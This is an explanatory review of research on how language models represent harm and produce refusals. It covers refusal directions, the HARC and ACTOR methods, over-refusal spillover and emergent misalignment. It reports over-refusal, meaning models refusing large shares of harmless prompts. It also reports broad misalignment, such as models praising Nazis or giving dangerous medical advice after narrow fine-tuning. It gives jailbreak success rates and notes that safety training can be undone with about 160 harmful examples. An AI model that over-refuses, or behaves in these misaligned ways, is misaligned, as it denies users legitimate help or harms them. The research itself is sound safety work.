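Evidence also comes from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) used pruning, which sets selected weights to zero, to find the weights behind several capabilities, including producing harmful text, detecting harmful requests and explaining why a request is harmful. The sets of weights hardly overlapped. But aggressively pruning refusal from Qwen 2.5 (14B) with an older method also led the model to explain harm wrongly, for example by attributing it to a request's cost or spelling errors. Removing refusal crudely can therefore also damage a model's judgement of harm, even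 if the two mostly depend on different weights.

### Several kinds of danger, one way to refuse

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that harmfulness directions may vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. Joad and colleagues similarly found that the refusal directions for hate speech and crime closely match.

If the finding is right, models already have some of what hazard-specific refusal requires. A developer could in principle use a harmfulness direction for biological weapons to trigger refusals of only those requests. But the refusals would still come from a stage that is largely shared across topics, so a direction for labour strikes would trigger them just as well.

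The directions for different kinds of harm also partly overlap. Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, computed directions for seven kinds of harm at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model. The directions for violence, financial crime, non-violent crime, and drugs and weapons stayed close together, while the direction for privacy violations remained apart. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) studied 55 narrower kinds of harm and found that their directions occupy a low-rank space, meaning a few dimensions capture most of the differences between them.

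Some of the apparent differences between dangers may be differences in subject matter. For each kind of harm, Maruyama and Pace subtracted activations on the same general pool of harmless requests from activations on the harmful ones. A direction for privacy violations could therefore partly represent personal data as a topic. Some of the arrangement of these directions was also already visible in the untrained network, which could not have learned anything about danger.

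### Reading the judgement directly

Zhao and colleagues also used the activations at the end of the request to build a detector called Latent Guard. It checks whether a new request's activations are closer to the model's typical activations on harmful requests or on harmless ones. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content.

Some of the tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. On a set of jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, Zhao and colleagues report on their project page that Latent Guard had an accuracy of 75% on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. This was one of Latent Guard's best results, and the two detectors were closer in other tests. Every prompt in the set was harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%, but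 Latent Guard was also good at recognizing harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused.

When the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the internal harmfulness signal stayed largely the same, and the detector continued to work. The models had learned to answer those requests while still representing them as harmful.

This led Zhao and colleagues to conjecture about why fine-tuning a model to accept unsafe requests in one area can make it unsafe in others. The fine-tuning may mostly change refusal signals that all areas share and leave the more category-specific representations of harm unchanged.

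*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support. The researchers compared 18 models from before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from each part's output. They also measured how much each part raised the probability of refusal words compared with words that begin a helpful answer.

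The classifiers could already recognize harmful requests before the assistant training, and they did not systematically improve afterwards. But the MLPs' push towards refusal on harmful requests grew in all 18 models, and the median share of this push from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. Altering the attention outputs changed refusal, but restoring the original MLP outputs in later layers removed much of that change. So the signal for harm feeds into refusal through a partly separate later stage. In six models that write out their reasoning, harm remained detectable throughout, but the strong push to refuse appeared only when the answer began.

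These results concern broad assistant training, whereas the conjecture is about narrow fine-tuning. Maruyama and Pace also found that the biggest shift in Olmo's harmfulness directions occurred between the base model and its first fine-tuned version. Stable classifier accuracy does not prove that the representation of harm has stayed the same, because a classifier can be just as accurate after such a shift.

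A more direct test would fine-tune a model to answer one kind of harmful request, such as those about fraud, and then examine its activations on requests about drugs or violence. If the conjecture is right, the refusal signal should weaken in every category while the harmfulness signals change little. Restoring the refusal signal to its earlier strength should then bring back refusals about drugs and violence, while restoring the harmfulness signals should have much less effect. If fine-tuning on fraud also weakened the harmfulness signals for drugs and violence, the conjecture would be wrong or incomplete.

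### Tying refusal to harmfulness

If a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, one remedy is to fine-tune it so that recognizing harm and refusing occur together. Chua and colleagues do this with a method called HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling). They apply it to the model's reply as well as the request, because they found that models often represent harm while writing a harmful answer even when they had not represented the request as harmful.

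The method first measures *p*ₕ, the cosine between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and *p*ᵣ, the cosine between the activation at the end of the template and the refusal direction. During training, each request adds a penalty:

for a harmful request, max(0, *m* − *p*ₕ) + max(0, *m* − *p*ᵣ)

for a harmless request, max(0, *p*ₕ) + max(0, *p*ᵣ)

The margin *m* is the level that both signals should reach on harmful requests. If *m* were 0.5, a harmful request with *p*ₕ = 0.6 and *p*ᵣ = 0.1 would get a penalty of 0.4, all due to the weak refusal signal. HARC applies the same kind of penalty to the first 32 tokens of the reply. It also trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests and penalizes changes in its answers to harmless ones. HARC applies the activation penalties at only two to four layers, chosen because harmfulness and refusal are most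 distinct there. Since training changes the activations, the researchers update the directions every 200 steps.

They tested the result on four kinds of jailbreak and on the safe prompts in XSTest. The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests and refusals.

| Model | Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Average capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
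| Llama 3.1 (8B) | None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 0.647 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 0.670 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | None added | 63.2% | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 0.630 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 0.717 |

HARC made both models more willing to answer safe XSTest prompts and harder to jailbreak. Another method cut the jailbreak success rate on Qwen to 1.9%, but it also made the model refuse every safe XSTest prompt. HARC penalizes changes to harmless answers and ordinary fine-tuning does not, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of coupling. The penalty could account for some of the difference in over-refusal and capability.

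The formula also links the two signals only indirectly, because it has separate terms for harmfulness and refusal and no term that makes one depend on the other. The model learns to produce both signals on the training requests, and after training the two directions were much more closely aligned in the chosen layers. This brings the model closer to the danger-bound hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the model can no longer refuse without representing danger.

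HARC was less effective against one of the four kinds of jailbreak, which still succeeded 29% of the time on Llama and 34% on Qwen. These prompts barely activated either direction, and HARC can only strengthen a harmfulness signal that already exists. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the success rate for this kind fell from 68.8% to 24.2%, while the other three kinds succeeded less than 1% of the time. Anyone who can retrain the model can undo HARC by training on roughly 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues think this is because HARC changes so little of the model.

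### Danger or wording?

A direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones may have little to do with danger if the two sets differ in other ways. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the datasets they had learned from, but often failed on other datasets. One probe on Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 99.4% to 7.5% on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% on the original datasets.

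To separate danger from sentence form, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests but keep their structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on the Llama model correctly classified only about 21% of the altered AdvBench requests as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased those requests, accuracy rose to 96%, so the probes had evidently learned the form of the requests. They also relied on alarming words, since they wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

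This objection applies less to Zhao and colleagues' results than it would to a probe's accuracy. Harmless requests that a model refuses often resemble harmful ones, yet the model's internal representations at the end of these requests were closer to those of other harmless requests. Steering also made a model say that a cake could cause harm, which should not happen if the direction represented only sentence form. Still, the direction could represent both danger and wording, and the model might respond only to the danger part. Latent Guard would then use both parts, and could fail on a new style of request even though steering worked.

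The harmfulness direction that HARC starts from has the same weakness, because it comes from 300 AdvBench requests and 300 ordinary requests from a different dataset. HARC's trained models rarely refuse the safe requests in XSTest, which suggests that they don't refuse requests just for containing alarming words, but XSTest doesn't control for every difference in form between the two datasets.

An untrained network is another useful control, since it can't represent danger. Maruyama and Pace scored their directions by how often a harmful request ranked above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were very high even near the start of training. Rewording the test requests lowered some early scores from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8, but the scores for violence and privacy stayed near the maximum. The untrained network scored close to chance only on Wang and colleagues'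 altered requests, which kept the original structure.

Training on more varied data can help a probe handle unfamiliar requests, but doesn't show what the probe detects. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested probes on three models, each time holding out one dataset from training. Adding a short instruction to classify the request improved the ranking of harmful over harmless requests by up to about four percentage points. In Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin therefore don't claim that the probe detects actual harmfulness.

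For hazard-specific refusal, the harmless examples also need to match the harmful ones in topic. A direction computed by contrasting requests to make a virus more transmissible with ordinary conversation might just represent virology. A better comparison would pair each dangerous request with a harmless virology question of similar length, vocabulary and form, then test the direction on pairs from another source. If steering along the direction made the model call a harmless virology question dangerous, but not a question about burglary, the direction would be a good candidate for a detector of that hazard.

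## When a model is trained to refuse one thing, what else does it start to refuse?

If a model refuses different subjects through much the same mechanism, teaching it to refuse one should make it refuse others too. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) provide a test of this with a political subject. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model that reasons in writing before it answers, to refuse requests for political manipulation. They wanted it to keep answering other political questions, as a civics tutor must.

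The researchers generated about 40,000 requests for propaganda, targeted persuasion and similar material, written in the voices of 38 invented personas ranging from moderates to radicals. They instructed Qwen to refuse each request and kept the response only if a separate classifier labeled it a refusal. The first attempt failed on 19.88% of the requests, but retrying with firmer instructions left 79 without a refusal. They then trained the model on the requests and its own refusals, without any harmless examples. The table gives the results after four passes through the data.

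| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for political manipulation refused | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Unsafe answers, averaged over three general tests of harmful requests | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 2.00% | 74.00% |

In the second row, safety appears to transfer to other topics. The model was trained only on political requests, yet it almost stopped giving unsafe answers about other kinds of harm.

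### Safer, or less willing to answer?

A model that refused everything would score 0% on unsafe answers, so a low score is evidence of better judgement only if the model still answers harmless requests. This model refused about 185 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, up from five, and its refusal rate on those prompts was nearly as high as on the political requests.

The model may have generalised from political manipulation to harm of all kinds, and separately started to refuse requests because they contain alarming words. Or it may have become more likely to refuse any request. Either change would produce all three rows of the table, so López-Ávila and colleagues report the safety gain only together with the over-refusal.

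Adding harmless examples can show how much of the safety gain remains once over-refusal comes back down. In a related run, the researchers added about 5,000 harmless requests with the model's own answers. The model then refused only 3.0% of the safe XSTest prompts and still refused 76.0% of the political target, but it gave unsafe answers 20.6% of the time, so about a fifth of the apparent safety gain remained. The comparison is rough because this run used only the refusals from the first attempt and trained for twelve passes instead of four, although the refusal-only model looked much the same after twelve.

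The harmless examples may also have removed some caution about requests that really are harmful. When Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model only on ordinary harmless requests, its rate of harmful answers on one test of plainly harmful requests rose from 1.1% to 6.8%. So the true transfer from politics to other harms could be more than a fifth of the apparent gain, but the experiment doesn't show how much more.

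Training a model directly on dangerous requests seems to work much better. ThinkSafe, the earlier method that López-Ávila and colleagues adapted, trained the same Qwen model on general harmful requests. In its published results, the model gave unsafe answers an average of 5.6% of the time on the same three tests, with only 1.2% over-refusal on XSTest. López-Ávila and colleagues could not confirm that the prompts and settings were identical, but the gap suggests that training a model to refuse propaganda only slightly improves its ability to refuse requests about weapons or fraud.

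Most of the over-refusal in Gupta and colleagues' Llama model came from the harmful training examples rather than from fine-tuning in general. They trained the model on jailbreaks that sometimes worked on it, each paired with one of its own safe responses. Its refusals of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks rose from 22% to 84%, and its refusals of ordinary harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32%. When they instead trained it on the same number of ordinary harmless requests, the rates rose only to 32% and 4.7%.

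### Pairs on the same subject

To teach the model where refusal should stop, López-Ávila and colleagues used a generator to write pairs of prompts, each pair on the same political subject, with one prompt asking for information and the other for persuasion. In a pair about the Australian Border Force, the harmless prompt asks what role the agency played in implementing a refugee policy in 2020, and the harmful one tells the model to argue that the agency's enforcement of the policy was malicious and deserves condemnation.

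The researchers added about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data and penalised the model for departing from its original behaviour on them. They then tested it on 1,539 new pairs. This was a different run from the one that produced 74% over-refusal.

Without the added prompts, the model refused 32.94% of the 1,539 harmless halves, or about 507 false refusals. With them, it refused 4.16%, or about 64. Its refusal rate on the harmful halves also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%, so the number it failed to refuse rose from about 125 to about 189. With the added prompts, the model therefore made about 443 fewer false refusals and failed to refuse about 64 more harmful requests, a ratio of roughly seven to one.

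Missing one harmful request to avoid seven wrongful refusals is a good trade if the worst outcome is a partisan essay. It might be a terrible one for pathogen enhancement, where a single missed request could matter more than wrongly refusing hundreds of students.

The researchers repeated the comparison on a second model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen that DeepSeek had trained to reason. All four runs in the table also included general harmless examples.

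| Model | Harmless halves in training? | Harmful halves refused | Harmless halves refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 90.6% | 53.0% | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 87.8% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek's model | No | 85.3% | 82.0% | 18.0% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek's model | Yes | 81.0% | 28.7% | 19.2% | 44.0% |

The repair made both models much better at telling political information from political persuasion, but it hardly changed their over-refusal on XSTest. López-Ávila and colleagues therefore built a separate set of examples to reduce over-refusal, made up of 11,955 harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "liquidate assets" in a question about venture capital.

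The pairs may also teach a simpler rule than the intended boundary. In both examples in *Safety for Whom?*, the harmless prompt is a question and the harmful one is a command, so a model could do well on such pairs by refusing political commands. The test pairs would not expose this shortcut because they came from the same generator, but testing the model on harmless political commands, such as an instruction to summarise the refugee policy, would expose it.

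The experiment also uses "harmful" in a special sense. The other printed example of a harmful prompt is a request for an argument that Pakistan's army should be disbanded and kept out of politics for good. A newspaper columnist might write that, or the attack on the Border Force, without endangering anyone. López-Ávila and colleagues acknowledge that whoever deploys the model chooses where to draw the line between harmful persuasion and legitimate political information, and that this line is "not objective ground truth". In effect, they successfully repurposed a safety method to make a model refuse a kind of political speech.

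### Harmless words in harmful examples

Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that refusal training teaches models to refuse in response to those words too. They define a refusal trigger as the wording that remains when the signs of harmful intent are removed from a training example. In one of their examples, the harmful request is how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office, and the trigger is how to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally and securely.

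The researchers used GPT-4o to extract the triggers and rewrite each one three times, with each version further from the original than the last. The most distant version of the filing-cabinet prompt is "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment." They then removed the safety training from a Llama 3 model, trained it to refuse the harmful requests, and tested it on the harmless versions.

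| Harmless prompt | Refused before training | Refused after training on refusals and harmless examples | Refused after training on refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100.0% |
| Trigger in other words | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100.0% |
| Trigger with one detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Trigger with several details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

In the middle column, refusals are less common for prompts further from the training examples, as the trigger account predicts. In the last column, distance hardly affects the refusal rate. A model trained only on refusals is never penalised for refusing everything, and this was also true of the refusal-only political run.

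Xue and colleagues also compared a model's internal activations on the triggers with those on ordinary chat questions. The questions the model wrongly refused were closer in activations to the triggers than the questions it answered. This is a correlation, but it suggests the overlap involves more than exact words.

If triggers cause over-refusal, they should also make good harmless training examples. The researchers trained the Llama model once with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from a public collection called Alpaca, and once with 248 prompts built from the triggers. It refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems after training with Alpaca, but only 1% after training with the triggers. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, refusals fell from almost 100% to 59%. But harmful answers rose from 1.4% to 8.0% on one of the safety tests.

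When the researchers built the harmless examples from more distant rewrites of the triggers, refusals of ordinary chat questions rose from 21% to as much as 60%. Harmless examples evidently help most when they closely resemble the harmful ones, as in López-Ávila and colleagues' pairs. Gupta and colleagues found a weaker version of the same effect. When they mixed their jailbreaks with an equal number of harmless prompts in the same style, refusals of such prompts fell from 84% to 49%, still more than twice the original rate.

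### How training on one prompt changes others

The trigger account identifies what harmful and harmless prompts have in common, but it doesn't explain how a refusal passes from one to the other. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, approach this through learning dynamics, the study of how training on one example changes a model's output on another. For one small training step, the change is approximately

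Δ log *π*(*y* | *x*′) ≈ −*η* *A*(*x*′) *K*(*x*′, *x*) *G*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is the prompt in the training example, *y* is the response the trainer wants, and *x*′ is some other prompt. *π* gives the model's probabilities for the next token, so the left-hand side is the change in the log-probability of *y* given *x*′. The terms on the right are as follows.

- *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.
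- *G*(*x*, *y*) is the error signal on the training prompt. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every possible token a raw score, and *G* records how the error would change if each score rose. The minus sign makes the step reduce the error.
- *K*(*x*′, *x*) is the kernel, which measures how far a change in the model's parameters that alters the scores on *x* also alters those on *x*′. If *z*(*x*) is the list of scores and ∇*z*(*x*) records how each score responds to each parameter, then *K*(*x*′, *x*) = ∇*z*(*x*′) ∇*z*(*x*)ᵀ, where ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of the second table.
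- *A*(*x*′) converts changes in the scores on *x*′ into changes in log-probability, taking account of the fact that probabilities must add up to 1.

Each token in a response depends on the tokens before it. To simplify, Lu and colleagues apply the formula only to the first token, reasoning that it largely determines whether the model will refuse.

A made-up example shows how spillover builds up. Suppose a model starts with a 1% chance of opening its reply to any prompt with "Sorry", and each training step on "How do I kill my neighbour?" raises the score of "Sorry" by 0.1 on that prompt. If the kernel is 80% as large for "How do I kill a Python process?" and 10% as large for a question about hurricanes, the same step raises the score by 0.08 on the Python question and 0.01 on the hurricane question. After 30 steps on the neighbour prompt alone, the scores have risen by 3.0, 2.4 and 0.3. Raising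 a score by *s* multiplies the odds of that token by *e*ˢ, so the chance of "Sorry" is now about 17% for the neighbour question, 10% for the Python question and 1.3% for the hurricane question.

Lu and colleagues estimated the kernel during safety training for 25 toxic prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary instructions. The kernel between the toxic prompts and their look-alikes stayed high and changed little. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), which develops the general framework, also describes the kernel as relatively stable, while the error signal changes as the model learns. If that holds, ordinary refusal training can't remove the similarity that causes the spillover and can only counteract it by adding examples that pull in the other direction.

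In a small Qwen model, the probability of refusing an ordinary question about how hurricanes form rose to about 10% in the early and middle stages of training, though the model still answered such questions. Over-refusal was milder than in Xue and colleagues' experiments, where a model refused nearly all school mathematics after training on 22,000 harmless examples. A Llama 3 model trained on 20,000 Alpaca instructions and 1,000 refusals still answered 79% of the safe XSTest prompts. Some of the benefit that Xue and colleagues report therefore probably reflects a starting model that over-refused unusually often.

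If the kernel account is right, making toxic prompts and their look-alikes less similar before refusal training should reduce the spillover. Lu and colleagues tested this by adding a preliminary stage that pushes the activations of the two groups apart at a middle layer, with the later layers frozen. They proved, under several simplifying assumptions, that this stage lowers an upper limit on the size of the kernel. Then they ran the same refusal training as before.

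The measured kernel between the two groups fell substantially, and so did over-refusal. On OR-Bench, a benchmark not used in training, the share of harmless prompts answered rose from 34% to 71% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 59% to 85% for Llama 3. The share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell only slightly, from 95% to 94% for Qwen and from 93% to 91% for Llama. Llama also lost some general ability, with its accuracy on one set of science questions falling from 45% to 39%.

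This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the similarity and the refusals changed too. But the extra stage also taught the model to distinguish the two groups, which could help in ways that don't involve the kernel.

The two accounts are compatible, since shared wording is one reason a model might process two prompts alike. But neither group of researchers studied political refusals. A request for propaganda and a request for a bomb share little vocabulary, and nobody has measured the kernel between them. Qwen3-8B also writes out its reasoning before answering, so its first output token may reveal much less about whether it will refuse.

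### Reasons without stock refusals

All these experiments vary the prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) instead keeps the harmful requests fixed and varies the responses. A typical safety example begins with a stock refusal, then explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim trained models on the refusal alone, the explanation alone, or both. They started from base models without earlier safety training and used 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary instructions each time.

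A response that gives only a reason for refusing still withholds help. For instance, when a user asks how to blow up a house, the model explains that doing so is illegal and dangerous but gives no instructions. The table shows how many of the safe XSTest prompts each model answered.

| Training response | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Mistral (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 56% | 50% | 31% |
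| Stock refusal and reason | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Reason only | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |

When asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained on both the stock refusal and the reasons said it could not help with anything potentially harmful, while the one trained only on reasons gave instructions. Removing the stock refusal made the models only slightly less safe. The reason-only models complied with at most 6% of the harmful requests in either of two sets, compared with at most 3% for models trained on both parts.

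Cutting each reason to its first sentence made it about as short as a stock refusal but preserved most of the benefit, so length doesn't explain the difference. The pattern also held with up to 2,048 safety examples and in models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters.

Further variations on the Llama model suggest that repetition is part of the problem. When every reason began with "Thank you for asking!", the share of safe XSTest prompts answered fell from 71% to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Using 15 different refusal phrases instead of one stock phrase raised the share from 39% to 55%. Moving the refusal to the end of the response raised it to 60%.

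The kernel formula may explain this, although Kim and Kim did not measure the kernel. If every harmful example begins with the same words, every training step raises the scores of the same first tokens, and small spillovers add up. Reasons begin in different ways, so their spillovers are spread over many tokens. Consistent with this, the model trained on both parts had far more concentrated first-token probabilities on the safe XSTest prompts than the reason-only model.

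When the refusals used in training gave a reason that named the requested act, such as counterfeiting money, the Llama model answered 80% of the safe prompts, compared with 66% when the reason referred more vaguely to "this kind of behavior". This suggests that refusal can be tied more closely to real hazards when the training responses state the hazard.

Kim and Kim also attached the stock refusal only to requests that contained one chosen word, which was about 51 of the 256. The other requests received only a reason. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, such as how to shoot a photograph, compared with 88% to 90% when the refusals were attached to a different word. The same thing happened with "drug", "kill", "money" and "steal", although each word had only 50 test questions and the smallest differences were two or three questions. Consistent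 with the trigger account, a few dozen examples were enough to tie extra refusals to a word, whatever the user meant by it.

Stock refusals used to be common in commercial models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% were identical. It found similar fixed phrases in Llama 3.1, but newer models tend to vary their wording and give reasons. If Kim and Kim's results carry over to full-scale training, that change in style could itself have reduced over-refusal.

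### Repairing a model afterwards

A developer with an over-cautious model may not want to repeat its safety training. In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) repair such models by adjusting the refusal direction. Their method, ACTOR, fine-tunes a single layer and needs prompts labelled harmful or harmless, but no written responses.

ACTOR first computes a refusal direction *R*, much as Arditi and colleagues did. For each prompt with activation *a*, it then finds the part of *a* that lies along *R*:

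proj(*a*) = (*R* · *a* / ‖*R*‖²) *R*

The training target is *a* − *α* proj(*a*) for a harmless prompt and *a* + *α* proj(*a*) for a harmful one, where the trainer chooses the constant *α*. If *α* is 0.5, a harmless prompt's activation should move back by 2 units if it extends 4 units along *R*, and by 0.5 if it extends 1 unit.

The shift is proportional because some prompts need a larger one than others. Dabas and colleagues searched for the smallest shift that would make a model answer each wrongly refused prompt, and found that its size correlated with the length of the projection (*r* = 0.63). A model they trained to shift every prompt by the same amount produced nonsense.

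The researchers trained models on 100 harmless prompts that looked harmful, 210 ordinary ones and a set of harmful ones. Across five tests of over-refusal, the average share of harmless prompts that Llama 2 (7B) answered rose from 62% to 91%. It still refused 99% of the harmful AdvBench requests. On one of the five tests, which contributed nothing to the training data, the share rose from 76% to 94%. The gain was smaller for a Gemma model, from 72% to 77%, and it refused 92.5% of harmful requests, down from 94%.

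Llama 2 was unusually cautious, so it had a lot of over-refusal to correct. The result still shows that over-refusal can be mostly repaired without new safety training, at least in that model. But ACTOR's definition of harm comes entirely from the labels, so different labels would change which requests it treats as harmful. Dabas and colleagues point out that the tests differ on what counts as harmful. One treats a request for illicit trading techniques as harmless, while others might forbid it.

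### How much is a matter of data?

A model's behaviour near the refusal boundary depends heavily on which harmless examples it sees in training. López-Ávila and colleagues kept the political refusals in the training data but varied the rest, and over-refusal on XSTest ranged from 3% to 74%. The 248 trigger-based prompts reduced over-refusal more than 22,000 generic prompts did. The closely matched virology questions that would help isolate a harmfulness direction should therefore be useful in training too.

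How a trainer uses safe examples also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. When Lu and colleagues added XSTest's safe prompts directly to the refusal training of their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it answered 53% of the OR-Bench prompts, compared with 71% when they used the same prompts in the earlier stage that separates activations. The starting model matters too, because the similarity between toxic prompts and their look-alikes was already there before the safety training began. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing remedies still give little insight into why models trained on correct labels refuse harmless requests.

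When training data confines a model's refusals to one topic, whoever chooses the data also chooses the topic. López-Ávila and colleagues used the same pipeline, with 30 new personas, to build a second set of about 40,000 refusals, this time about religion, along with matching harmless prompts. They didn't have to change the method to change the topic, but they have not reported training a model on this set, so how well it would work is unknown.

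## Why does training favour broad behaviour, and can it be kept narrow?

The most detailed research on why a narrow lesson spreads concerns harmful behaviour, not refusal. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how models taught only to write insecure code later praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could learn only the narrow lesson and, if so, why it normally learns the broad one.

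A model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions unrelated to medicine. The model still became broadly misaligned when five-sixths of the data was good advice on other subjects. When bad medical advice made up only about a twelfth of the data, the general misalignment disappeared, but by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

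### Holding other behaviour fixed

The researchers then added a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. If *p* and *q* both assign probabilities to the possible next tokens *y*, then

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) log [*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)]

where the sum runs over all tokens. The result is zero when *p* and *q* agree. If the original model chose between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the new model gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.51. The full training loss is

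*L* = *L*(medical) + *λ* × average of *D*(*p*(new) ‖ *p*(original)) on other subjects

*L*(medical) is the ordinary loss, which falls as the model assigns higher probability to the training answers, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers made the examples for the other subjects by having GPT-4o rewrite the medical ones as close parallels in fields such as finance.

With a strong penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, so a model can learn only the narrow behaviour. Some models trained with a weaker penalty also looked narrow, but they had learned the broad behaviour too weakly for it to show. They became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes from fine-tuning.

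### Efficiency and stability

Soligo's team compared the narrow and broad solutions in three kinds of fine-tuning, from a single steering vector to a larger set of added weights, all at one layer of a 48-layer model.

They call a solution efficient if it reaches a low loss with a small change to the model. To measure this, they multiplied each learned change by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical training data. The narrow solution typically needed a larger change to reach its lowest loss, which was still higher than the broad solution's. The broad solution also moved the model's answers about twice as far from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, even on medical questions.

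Stability is how well a solution withstands disturbance. The researchers replaced the learned change *x* with

*x*′ = √(1 − *ε*²) *x* + *ε* *y*

where *y* is noise at right angles to *x*. If *ε* is 0.6, the result keeps 80% of the original change and adds 60% of the noise. At any given noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution, in all three kinds of fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training on the medical data, it became broadly misaligned.

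That last result is the strongest of the three, because ordinary training moved the model to the broad solution even though it already gave bad advice only about medicine and there was no obvious reason for it to change. The narrow solution's higher loss is not surprising in itself, since an extra penalty usually raises the loss on the main task.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested whether changing only the learning rate could avoid this. They tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one subject, and none produced better behaviour outside that subject at a similar or lower training loss. They caution that the schedules may not have led to meaningfully different solutions.

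### What a condition costs

One hypothesis from the researchers is that training favours broad behaviour because a model with a narrow rule has to recognise when the rule applies. A model that learns to give bad advice only on medical questions is penalised in training for each medical question it fails to recognise, while a model that always gives bad advice avoids this penalty because it doesn't need to identify the topic.

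Suppose the broad habit gives every bad training answer a probability of 0.90. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, or 0.105. Suppose also that the narrow rule misses 2% of medical questions. It gives the training answer a slightly higher probability, 0.92, when it identifies a question as medical, but only 0.01 when it misses one.

| Loss | Broad habit | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
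| On a medical question the rule recognises | 0.105 | 0.083 |
| On a medical question the rule misses | 0.105 | 4.605 |
| Average over medical questions | 0.105 | 0.174 |
| Average when a tenth of the examples are harmless | 0.325 | 0.165 |

In this example, the narrow rule does better on 98 out of 100 questions but still has the higher average loss. It would need to miss fewer than about one question in 200 to have the lower average loss.

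Language models are good at recognising medical questions, so they may rarely miss one outright. But uncertainty also raises the loss. A question about jaw pain could be medical or dental, and a model that is only 95% sure the rule applies must hedge its prediction. Its loss on that question would be about 0.134, still above the broad habit's 0.105.

The last row of the table adds harmless questions with good answers. The broad habit gives these answers a probability of 0.10 and the narrow rule gives them 0.92, so the narrow rule is now clearly favoured. On this account, harmless examples should keep training narrow, yet Soligo and colleagues' model was broadly misaligned even when five-sixths of its data was good advice. Perhaps the good advice ruled out misbehaving everywhere but still let the model learn to misbehave under some condition other than "medical".

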